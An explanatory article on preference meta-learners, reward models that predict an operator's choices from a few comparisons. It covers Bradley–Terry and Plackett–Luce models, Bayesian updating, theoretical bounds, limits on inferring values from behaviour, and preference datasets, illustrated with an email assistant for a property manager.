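# Preference meta-learners: models that learn an operator's preferences from few comparisons

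## What a preference meta-learner is

A preference meta-learner is a machine-learning model that uses only a few of a person's past choices to predict which option that person would choose. It needs so few because it was trained on the choices of many other people, or on many other tasks. People usually build one so that an AI assistant can act on its predictions and ask fewer questions. The operator is the person whose choices the model predicts and for whom the assistant acts.

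For example, a property manager named Ruth might have an email assistant that drafts her replies to tenants. In the first week, the assistant doesn't know her preferences, so it shows her two drafts for nearly every message and she picks the better one. She chooses drafts that answer in the first line over ones that open with a pleasantry. She also chooses short drafts over long ones, unless the tenant is upset, when she prefers a longer, warmer reply. By the tenth week, the assistant should write a single draft in her style for a message about a broken boiler. It should offer two drafts only when her past choices don't settle which she would prefer, such as the first time she has to refuse a tenant she likes. The drafts must also be at least as good as before, because any assistant can stop asking by guessing.

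People notice when tools fail at this. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMail*, watched eight people write delicate emails with existing AI tools. One complained that the drafts always opened with "I hope this message finds you well", and that they had to make the same correction every time because nothing saved it. The researchers then built a tool that lets people store a strategy and reapply earlier edits with one click. In a 16-person evaluation, reuse cut setup time by 58.5% and made the task 42% faster. A preference meta-learner should infer such habits from people's choices, without anyone having to store them, but these figures give some idea of how much time people lose by starting from scratch.

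### From choices to scores

A comparison is one piece of feedback in which a person picks the better of two options, and a ranking orders more than two. Neither shows how much better one option is than another. To turn this feedback into predictions about options that nobody has compared, a system usually uses a reward model, which gives each option a score and is trained to score preferred options above rejected ones.

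The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If options A and B have scores $u_A$ and $u_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

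The probability that one draft beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. A draft that scores 2 beats one that scores 1 with probability 0.73, and a draft that scores 12 beats one that scores 11 with the same probability. If the gap is zero, the probability is 0.5, and if the gap is 3, the higher-scoring draft wins with probability 0.95.

Training runs the formula in reverse. Write $x$ for the tenant's message, $y^+$ for the draft Ruth chose and $y^-$ for the one she rejected. The training procedure adjusts the reward model $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of

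$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

over all her comparisons. If Ruth picks the draft that already scored one point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks the other one it is 1.31, and the scores move further. Since $r$ computes a score from the text of the message and the draft, it can also score drafts that Ruth has never seen.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to rankings. It treats a ranking as a run of separate choices, as *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) explains: first the best of all the options, then the best of those remaining, and so on down. At each step an option's chance is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. For three drafts,

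$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B} + e^{u_C}} \times \frac{e^{u_B}}{e^{u_B} + e^{u_C}}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With only two drafts, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Both models use few parameters because they make restrictive assumptions about preferences. Ten drafts make 45 pairs, so a full description of someone's choices among them needs 45 probabilities. Bradley–Terry needs only nine free numbers because it assumes that all ten drafts sit on one line from worst to best. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. Suppose Ruth is evenly torn between a warm draft and a brief one, and the assistant adds a near-copy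 of the brief one. The model now gives all three drafts equal probability, so the warm draft drops from a half to a third even though Ruth's preferences haven't changed.

### One goal at a time

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) strongly influenced the modern use of reward models in training AI agents. Its aim was to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. While the agent practised, using the reward model's predictions as its reward, the system sent pairs of clips from that practice to the contractors and kept refitting the reward model to all their answers so far.

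Because the reward model scored most of the agent's behavior, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the abstract published with the conference proceedings. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

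Nine hundred comparisons are few enough for teaching a backflip but far too many for Ruth's email. Each reward model learned one goal and the next started from scratch, so the backflip answers didn't help with the next behaviour. The method also treated the people who answered as interchangeable. On the Atari games, human answers often worked slightly worse than computer-generated ones, and Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason. They treated differences between people as noise, whereas a preference meta-learner has to learn from those differences.

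### Practising on many small problems

Meta-learning means training a model on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from few examples. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to preferences by splitting each person's comparisons into two sets. The model adapts to the first, called the support set, and is scored on the second, called the query set.

Suppose a company has 20 comparisons from each of 1,000 property managers. Training picks one manager, lets the model adapt to ten of her comparisons, and tests it on the other ten. The errors on those ten then correct the shared part of the model, the part that every manager starts from. Then comes the next manager. After enough rounds the shared part is a good place to start adapting from, which is a different thing from being a good guess about everyone. The split matters because a model tested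 on the comparisons it had just adapted to could do well by memorising them. (Adapting can mean changing a few of the model's weights, or just reading the ten choices as input.)

The two simpler approaches are to train a separate reward model for each person or a single model for everyone. The separate models overfit, because ten comparisons are far too few to train one. The single model averages people's preferences, so if half the managers like brief drafts and the other half like warm ones, it scores the two styles alike and is right about half the time for each group.

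Ruth is an unseen operator, meaning that training included no data from her. The model learns her preferences only from a few comparisons she gives afterwards.

In much of the work on language models, each person counts as one small problem. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) needs only a tag on every comparison that identifies who made it. Its model is given a few of a person's labelled choices and learns to predict one it hasn't seen. Other people's choices can help with this because tastes differ in shared ways. In the user study in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants often cared about the same broad dimensions but differed in which direction they preferred. So a model can learn from a thousand managers that people disagree about length and warmth, but it needs Ruth's own answers to learn which she prefers. There is some evidence that this works outside simulation.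 Singh and colleagues report that their personalised answers beat unpersonalised ones 87% of the time with synthetic users and 70% of the time with real ones. The two figures cover different mixes of tasks, so the drop is hard to interpret precisely, but it is a reason to be careful with results that rest on simulated people alone.

Alternatively, each learning problem can be a task, with the same person wanting different things in different tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) applies this to robot arms, where comparisons about opening windows and drawers might help a robot learn what a person wants it to do with a door. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks and then adapted it to six new ones. Their method generally matched an earlier one that used no prior tasks and needed up to 50,000 comparisons on some tasks,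 and it did so with about a twentieth of the comparisons. A program answered the comparisons for both methods in these experiments, but the new method needed few enough that real people could teach the robot some tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better when a new task is very unlike the old ones.

Ruth needs both kinds of learning, because she is new to the assistant in week one and may want it to choose a plumber by week ten. Success at the first kind is weak evidence of success at the second. A model that learns a new person's taste in emails from ten comparisons may have learned nothing about how taste in emails relates to taste in plumbers.

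### Predict, act or ask, record, update

Once deployed, the model scores the candidate drafts whenever a message arrives. The assistant uses the top draft if it scores far enough above the rest, and shows Ruth the top two if their scores are close. When she chooses, the assistant adds her answer to her record, and the model adapts to the longer record to predict her preference slightly better for the next message.

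*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) adds a step missing from this version, in which the user corrects the system after it acts. In the paper's example, a household robot fetches drinks for a woman called Kate. On the first day it has no record of her, so it asks and learns that she likes Coke. On the second day it brings Coke without asking, and Kate tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by now she wants coffee. Asking first helps only when the system can detect a gap in what it knows. On the second and third days there was no apparent gap, so the record could only be corrected after the robot acted. The system keeps its record as short written notes, where a preference meta-learner might use a reward model, but the loop is the same.

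Asking for a comparison interrupts the operator and can also give them worse answers, most clearly when every action is also a question. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) study a tutoring chatbot that answers each question twice, in two teaching styles, and records which answer the student picks. The student has to read both, so their measure adds up how far each falls short of the best answer available. Even a tutor that knew the student perfectly would have some shortfall, because the second answer can't also be the best. Their method uses what it learned in earlier sessions as the starting point for each new student. In tests where language models played the students, it removed 44–48% of the avoidable shortfall that would have come from choosing pairs at random.

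### Three things to judge

The standard measure of a preference meta-learner is its accuracy on unseen operators. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen option above the rejected one, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

Another measure is the number of questions asked per decision, which for Ruth should fall from nearly one to something much smaller. Liang and colleagues track a similar measure, the share of tasks on which the person gave any feedback. A low number isn't necessarily good. One of their comparison agents could ask questions before acting but could not take corrections afterwards. When the simulated users' preferences changed, it rarely asked anything, because its old notes seemed to cover every case. It then got 35.7% of the household tasks right, while an agent with no memory got 44.8%.

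Faithfulness is the hardest to measure. A model is faithful if it agrees with what this particular operator would choose, and on reflection endorse, rather than with what an average person would choose. A model can be accurate without being faithful. Suppose that in 80 of 100 test pairs nearly everyone prefers the same draft, say because the other one is full of mistakes, and that people split evenly on the remaining 20. A model that ignores Ruth and predicts the average person's choice will still get about 90 right. Matching her clicks isn't enough either. If she spent her first week picking the shorter draft because she was rushed, a model that reproduces those picks could still send tenants replies that she would dislike when she had more time.

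## What comparisons reveal and why a few can be enough

Each comparison has two possible answers, so ten comparisons give at most ten bits of information about the person who answered them. That is too little to describe someone's taste in email from scratch, but it can be enough to identify which of several known kinds of person they are. Training on other people's choices supplies the list of kinds and a prior, which is the probability of each kind before the new operator has answered anything. Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities after each answer. Most preference meta-learners only approximate this calculation inside a neural network, but with three kinds of people the whole calculation fits in a small table.

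### Three kinds of people

Suppose a draft earns 1 or 0 each for brevity and thoroughness, and a person's score for the draft is a weighted sum of the two. Half the people in the training data give brevity a weight of 2 and thoroughness a weight of 0, written (2, 0). Another 30% have weights (0, 2), and the remaining 20% have (1, 1). Omar, a property manager who has just started using the same assistant as Ruth, has to choose between a brief draft and a thorough one.

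Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone picks the thorough draft is the logistic function of their weight on thoroughness minus their weight on brevity. That comes to 0.12 for a (2, 0) person, 0.88 for a (0, 2) person and 0.50 for a (1, 1) person. Before Omar has answered anything, the forecast is the average of these chances, weighted by how common each kind of person is:

$$0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.3 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.42$$

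Omar picks the thorough draft. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's share by the chance that a member of that group would make this choice, which gives 0.060, 0.264 and 0.100. Dividing each result by their total makes the shares add up to 1 again. Omar then picks a thorough draft over a brief one a second time, and the calculation repeats.

| Weights (brevity, thoroughness) | Chance of picking the thorough draft | Share before any answer | After one answer | After two |
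|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| **Forecast for Omar's next choice** | | **0.42** | **0.68** | **0.80** |

The forecast changes quickly because the groups' preferences are far apart. A (2, 0) person picks the thorough draft only about one time in eight, so a single choice of that draft cuts the probability that the operator belongs to this group, the largest, from 50% to 14%. If everyone in training had been close to (1, 1), the same two answers would have changed the forecast very little.

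A slip doesn't undo the learning either. If Omar picks the brief draft the third time, the forecast drops to 0.64, still well above where it began, and the share of (1, 1) people rises from 17% to 42%. By contrast, ordinary training that fits weights to Omar's first two answers alone never converges. Larger weights always fit two identical choices slightly better, so the forecast approaches certainty from only two answers.

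### A taste that nobody in training had

Priya cares only about warmth, with a weight of 3. Nobody in the training data cared about warmth. Given two drafts that differ only in warmth, she picks the warmer one 95% of the time, while each of the three known kinds of people would pick it half the time. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies every kind's share by the same 0.5, rescaling cancels that factor, and the forecast is still 0.5 after two thousand answers.

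Priya fares worse if warmth coincides with something the model does represent. Suppose the thorough drafts in her first two comparisons are also the warm ones. She picks them, the shares move as they did for Omar, and the model gives her a 0.80 chance of picking the next thorough draft. If that draft is cold and the brief one is warm, her real chance of picking it is 0.05. If warmth later appears equally often in brief and thorough drafts, her choices between the two look like coin flips, and the shares drift towards (1, 1). With enough answers, the model becomes almost certain of a wrong description of Priya.

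A model that allows any mixture of weights, instead of three fixed kinds, can represent someone with weights of (3, −1) even if nobody in the training data had those weights. It still can't help Priya if it learned its features from the training choices, because it can't learn about a quality that didn't affect any of those choices.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives an exact version of this requirement. In its model, each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of shared features, and regret is the total amount by which the system's picks fall short of each person's best option. If people's weights together cover every direction of preference that could change which response is best, a simple learner's regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long it runs. Otherwise, regret grows at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class. Directions that can't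 change the best response don't matter, so an assistant whose drafts are all equally warm can ignore warmth without increasing its regret.

The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of people and a clear gap between each person's best and second-best options. It doesn't cover someone who arrives later with a new taste, so Priya could be badly served even where the condition holds. Kang also points out that experimental results are mixed, and that in some studies models without personalisation match or beat personalised ones. One possible reason is that the training data lacks relevant diversity.

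### Why the count can stay small

Real reward models compute hundreds or thousands of features from a piece of text, so a list of three kinds of people won't do. The usual replacement is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior over the weights. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, gives the approximate update after $t$ comparisons:

$$\Lambda_t = \Sigma_0^{-1} + \sum_{s \le t} p_s(1-p_s)\, x_s x_s^\top$$

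Here $\Sigma_0$ describes how uncertain the prior is in each direction, $\Lambda_t$ is the precision (the inverse of uncertainty), $x_s$ is the difference in features between the two drafts in comparison $s$, and $p_s$ is the predicted chance that the first one wins. Each comparison adds precision only along the direction in which the two drafts differ, so if they differ only in length, the model learns about the operator's preference for length.

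A few comparisons can be enough mainly because training can establish in advance that people differ along only a few directions. If the prior variance in a direction is 1, an evenly balanced comparison between drafts one unit apart adds 0.25 to the precision, so twelve comparisons raise the precision from 1 to 4 and cut the variance to a quarter. Doing that for a thousand features, one at a time, takes 12,000 comparisons. If training has established that people differ along only five directions, the prior is already precise in all the others, and 60 comparisons are enough.

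Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, state the same dependence as a theorem for one set of weights. With $d$ known features and $n$ comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The number of comparisons needed for a given error therefore grows in proportion to $d$. The theorem assumes that Bradley–Terry holds and that scores are linear in the features, and it bounds error only in the directions that the comparisons covered. An assistant that acts on its scores can therefore still choose badly. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which always picking the top-scoring option falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the model has, because an option that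 rarely appeared in the comparisons can get a high score by luck. Lowering the scores of such options fixes the problem.

For a new person, the bound to look at comes from Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their method learns $k$ shared features from $m$ past people with $n$ comparisons each. It then freezes the features and fits only the new person's $k$ weights, again from $n$ comparisons. Leaving out a regularisation term and some factors that depend on the range of the scores, the resulting behaviour falls short of the target by at most roughly

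$$C\sqrt{\frac{k \log(M/\delta)}{mn} + \frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The fraction with $mn$ in the denominator is the part of the shortfall that comes from learning the shared features, which uses data from all the past people. $M$ measures how many different sets of features the training had to choose among, and the full number of raw features affects the result only through $M$. The other fraction is the part that comes from estimating the new person's preferences in terms of the shared features, and it depends only on $k$. $C$ is large when the comparisons rarely included the kind of response that the best policy would produce. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on a shortfall proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case, so the dependence on $k$ is unavoidable.

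The assumptions are demanding. The new person's scores must be a weighted sum of the same $k$ features, which Priya's are not. The past people's weights must be spread over all $k$ dimensions. Any two sets of features that explain the choices equally well must be the same up to a rotation. There must also be enough comparisons for sample averages to come within 10% of the true averages.

Even then, the bound shows how the shortfall scales but is too loose for planning how many comparisons to collect. If scores can range from −2 to 2, the shortfall can never exceed 4. But with two shared features, 95% confidence and every unspecified constant set to 1, the term for placing the new person is enough by itself to keep the bound above 4 until that person has answered nearly a thousand comparisons.

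Simulations give far smaller figures. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text. This makes 8,192 possible people, so singling one out takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers. The model had to learn its own features from its training raters' choices. It then predicted about 70% of new people's choices after ten comparisons each, and 30 were enough for it to adapt well. Once the features are frozen, finding a person's weights is ordinary logistic regression. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that this avoids the instability of learning the features themselves.

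As a control in the same experiment, Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights in much the same way to features from a model that had pooled everyone's choices without recording who made them. This worked no better than not personalising. So a few comparisons are enough because the features were learned by telling people apart, not merely because there are few weights to fit. The invented people never contradicted themselves, though, so 30 is an optimistic figure for real people.

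Barreto and colleagues also derive how far a model's error on its training data can stray from its error on the wider population. The main term in their bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the error varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much it varies across people. More comparisons per person shrink only the within-person part, and only more people shrink both. For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest with a single comparison from each person. Taken literally, that would be bad advice for meta-learning, which needs at least two comparisons from the same person to learn that a liking for brevity on Monday predicts one on Tuesday.

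The comparisons also have to resemble the decisions the model will be used for. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained the same simple reward model separately on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They then tested each version on general instruction-following. The two versions trained on safety-related comparisons got 74% and 75% right. The one trained on a broader dataset got 78%, and the one whose training pairs came from the same source as the test got 82%.

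### Gaussian processes and crowds

Bayesian models of preference are older than large language models. Chu and Ghahramani proposed one for a single person in 2005, and Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, restate it compactly. An unknown function $f$ gives every option a score. Each time the person chooses, random noise disturbs both scores and the person picks whichever comes out higher. The chance of preferring $u$ to $v$ is then

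$$P(u \succ v) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(u) - f(v)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same S-shape as the logistic function. The prior over $f$ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. It makes similar options likely to have similar scores, and a function $k$, the kernel, defines how similar two options are.

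Houlsby and colleagues show that similarity between options translates directly into similarity between comparisons:

$$k_{\text{pref}}\big((u_1,v_1),(u_2,v_2)\big) = k(u_1,u_2) + k(v_1,v_2) - k(u_1,v_2) - k(v_1,u_2)$$

For example, Ruth compares a short and a long draft about a boiler, and the assistant has to predict her choice between a short and a long draft about a leak. The two short drafts have a similarity of 0.8, as do the two long ones. Every short–long pair has a similarity of 0.1, and each draft has a similarity of 1 with itself. The formula gives 1.4 between the comparisons and 1.8 between either comparison and itself. Before she answers, the two score gaps therefore have a correlation of 0.78, so her answer about the boiler is strong evidence of what she will choose for the leak.

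The model's forecasts also move closer to 0.5 when its score estimates are uncertain. With the noise scaled to 1, an estimated gap of 2 gives a forecast of 0.98 if the estimate is exact, but 0.84 if the gap has a variance of 3. Omar's forecast was 0.80 instead of 0.88 for the same reason.

This prior covers options but not people, so Ruth's answers don't help predict Omar's preferences. Houlsby and co-authors introduced a collaborative version in 2012 that shares information between people, which Simpson and Gurevych describe and extend in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019). The 2012 model treats each person's taste as a mixture of shared scoring functions and puts Gaussian-process priors on both the functions and the mixing weights, so it can use facts about people as well as options. It predicts only which of two options would win, without scoring them individually,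 and its memory use grows with the number of people and comparisons.

Simpson and Gurevych's model scales to thousands of people and adds a consensus score. Person $j$'s score for option $a$ is

$$f(a, j) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} v_c(a)\, w_c(j) + t(a)$$

where $t$ is the crowd's shared opinion, each $v_c$ is one way in which tastes vary, and $w_c(j)$ is how far person $j$ goes along with it. In their example of book recommendations, one $v_c$ might rank science fiction novels. Two readers who agree about science fiction and disagree about romance can then share what they have in common, whereas a method that sorted readers into separate groups would have to put them together or apart. A reader who hasn't answered anything still gets the consensus ranking. In their experiments, modelling individuals improved predictions of the consensus, and modelling the consensus improved predictions for individuals.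 Current low-rank reward models keep the weighted sum and use a neural network to compute the shared functions.

### What unlimited answers would leave open

So far we have discussed how fast a model learns, but comparisons could not reveal some facts about Ruth even if she answered them forever.

Choices depend only on the gaps between scores, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, as Pukdee and colleagues note. The assistant can therefore learn that one reply to a tenant is better than another without learning whether either is good enough to send. Adding "send nothing" to the options Ruth compares solves this.

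Comparisons don't reveal the scale of the scores either. In the Gaussian-process model, only the ratio of the score gap to the noise affects the choices, and Houlsby and colleagues set the noise to a convenient value. A manager with strong preferences who clicks carelessly can therefore produce the same record as a careful manager with mild preferences. Anyone who reads a large score gap as a strong preference is assuming that people are equally careful.

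These two ambiguities don't harm predictions, but a false Bradley–Terry assumption does. The model implies that odds multiply, so if Ruth prefers A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, she must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when people's choices break this pattern, training still converges to the scores whose predictions come closest to the real choice probabilities. Suppose Ruth prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. The closest fit gives all three drafts the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is wrong by 30 percentage points, and more data won't reduce the error.

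Pukdee and colleagues measured this leftover error with artificial preferences, comparing a case where Bradley–Terry held with one where it didn't. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores had moved close to the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where Bradley–Terry held and 6.6 where it didn't. The gap for a real person would depend on how far that person's choices depart from Bradley–Terry, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that Bradley–Terry may well be the wrong model for the data if a system makes its "preferred" drafts by editing the rejected ones, as an email assistant easily could.

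### Values and mistakes

Ruth picked short drafts in her first week because she was rushed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching her choose could never establish this. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, biases included. Both are hidden from the observer. Ruth may want short drafts and choose well, want long ones and reliably pick the wrong draft, or want nothing in particular and click from habit. With a suitable planner, each explanation predicts every click equally well. Further observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict behaviour perfectly.

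They find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so "wants the opposite and always fails" is about as simple as the sensible account. "No wants, just this behaviour" is among the simplest accounts of all. Both results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the empty ones. Their support for this is informal. For example, people disagree across cultures about what counts as rational, and even one person's judgements shift with the order of the questions.

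This matters once the assistant writes to tenants on Ruth's behalf, because it should write short emails under one explanation and long ones under another. It would not matter if the assistant only had to predict clicks.

Bradley–Terry avoids the worst of the problem by giving the higher-scoring option the better chance of winning, which assumes that people choose what they want more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one that observation can't supply. They hope that a few weak assumptions of this kind will be enough, given enough data. Bradley–Terry's assumption is easy to accept for emails about boilers, and it rules out the possibility that Ruth always picks the draft she likes less. But the model also treats every mistake as random, and a week of hurried choices produces mistakes that lean in one direction.

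Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a system could learn such systematic mistakes from data. Each experiment used many tasks performed by one kind of simulated agent and assumed that the agent planned the same way every time, although people sometimes cite the work as if it learned biases across many people. The agents moved around small grids containing rewards and penalties. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half of the versions also acted with random noise. A neural network learned how the agent planned, and the system then inferred the agent's preferences. The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred preferences.

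| What the method assumed about the agent | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| It plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| It plans well, with random noise | 79.7% |
| Its planning is learnable from tasks where the reward is known | 89.5% |
| Its planning is learnable, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Its planning is learnable, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the agent's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only if the researchers either told the system what the agent wanted in some tasks or had it start by modeling the agent as nearly rational. Without either, the system collected almost no reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

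The most telling result is in the appendix. On new grids, the version without a starting point predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, against 63.6% for the version that started near rationality. Yet acting on the preferences it inferred for that agent earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, against 88.5% for the other version. It predicted behaviour better but had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. High accuracy on held-out choices therefore isn't enough to show that a preference meta-learner's scores are safe to act on.

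Shah and colleagues were cautious about their own method because the neural network planned inaccurately. Replacing it with an exact planning calculation raised the score for the perfect agent from about 87% to 98%. But that calculation assumed an agent without noise and averaged only 71.9% across all the agents. For future work, they suggested meta-learning a prior over planners, which is close to what learning biases across many people would require.

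That could help with biases that vary. If managers pick short drafts when they are busy but change their minds when asked again with more time, a model trained on a thousand of them could learn how hurry shifts choices and correct for it in Ruth's case. A bias that everyone shares all the time offers no such contrast, so it would look just like a common taste. If a model accounts for a bias correctly, mistakes can even help it learn preferences. The 2021 paper *Human irrationality* gives the example of someone near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person backs away whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist shows their preference by taking the risk and heading for that reward.

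Someone still has to decide that the leisurely answer is the real one. In the blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes leaving this decision to the person. The AI starts from the preferences people reveal through their choices, then corrects for influences they would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry. An influence counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, agrees to call it one. These levels can conflict. Most people would agree that adding an unwanted option to a menu shouldn't change what they pick, but someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks that rule and would happily defend it. Armstrong gives priority to the higher-level preference in such cases, but admits that it isn't clear how to weigh the levels against each other.

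The proposal is practical for Ruth because she can tell the assistant to ignore her first week. It is less secure when the assistant has to ask her, because the wording of a question can shape what she endorses. Armstrong suggests having the AI work out what a person wanted over a past period, such as the previous year, because the AI can no longer influence that period. This protects the record of Ruth's clicks, but the assistant could still influence her answers when it asks which clicks were mistakes.

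## Collecting preferences from real and simulated people

Preference meta-learners train on comparisons labelled by person, and little public data of this kind exists. *EpiPersona* (2026) names Arena and PRISM as among the few datasets with real people's identities, several records per person and enough disagreement to be worth modelling. Researchers therefore reuse a handful of datasets and often simulate people.

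### Many people or many comparisons

A fixed budget can pay for a few comparisons from each of many people or many comparisons from each of a few. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each person to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something the person valued and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two versions of each reply for the participant to rate. Four rated answers can easily be converted into up to six pairwise comparisons.

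Cai and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than six dialogues, which left 1,287 people with about six dialogues each. They also used Reddit TLDR, in which people pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. There they dropped everyone with fewer than 50 comparisons, which left only 40 people but about 3,750 comparisons each.

A larger group is more likely to include people with unusual tastes. If one person in a hundred has a particular taste, a random group of 40 has a 67% chance of including nobody who shares it. A group of 1,287 would include about 13 people who do.

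Having many comparisons per person helps with measurement. Cai and colleagues set aside half of each person's data for testing, which is about three dialogues per person in PRISM and nearly 1,900 comparisons in Reddit TLDR. Small test sets make some people look badly served by chance. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time for every single person, and each person has ten independent test pairs. The unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' model scored about 38% for the worst-served tenth, so that figure alone doesn't show that the model fails those particular people. (Their test sets may hold more than ten pairs each, but pairs from the same dialogue aren't independent.)

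Training left out most of the Reddit data. It used 100 or 150 comparisons from each person in the training group and 50 from each new person, because a real operator would never supply thousands.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) collected 100 judgments from each of 21 people on helpfulness, and the same again on harmlessness. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) has only ten people, but each judged what a robot should do in 1,800 scenarios.

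### Simulated people

The UF-P datasets contain the simplest simulated people. The datasets start from UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers with separate ratings for several qualities. In UF-P-2, one simulated person always prefers the more helpful answer and the other always prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds one person who judges by instruction-following and one who judges by truthfulness.

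In the experiments in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, the same two or four simulated people appear in training and testing, with new prompts in testing. A good score therefore shows that the model can recognise a type of person it was trained on, which takes one bit of information for UF-P-2. The two people in UF-P-2 also disagree far more than real people do. A single model for everyone scores about 50% on UF-P-2, but about 64% on PRISM, which uses real people's preferences. Nobody in UF-P weighs one quality against another, or has preferences that depend on the situation, such as wanting brevity in most emails but warmth when a tenant is upset.

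PersonalLLM simulates people with mixed preferences by giving each person a different set of weights on ten existing reward models. The person prefers whichever answer has the higher weighted total. This method can produce any number of different people, but they all fit the weighted-sum assumption of the earlier theorems, so none can care, as Priya does, about a quality that the ten reward models don't measure. The simulated people also never make mistakes or hesitate, because the weighted totals determine every choice.

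A language model can also simulate a person from a written description. Singh and colleagues used publicly available language models to generate more than a million preferences this way, since real ones were too hard to collect at that scale. For general questions, they wrote 30 personas for each combination of age, location and gender, 1,500 in all. Some questions were ones anyone might ask, and others related to a particular trait.

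Singh and colleagues found that the simulated data had to be both diverse and self-consistent for the training to carry over to real people. If all the personas want much the same thing, a model can do well by predicting the average and ignoring the support set. If a persona's choices are inconsistent, its support set doesn't predict its query set, and the model again learns to ignore it. However, this consistency also makes personas too easy as a test.

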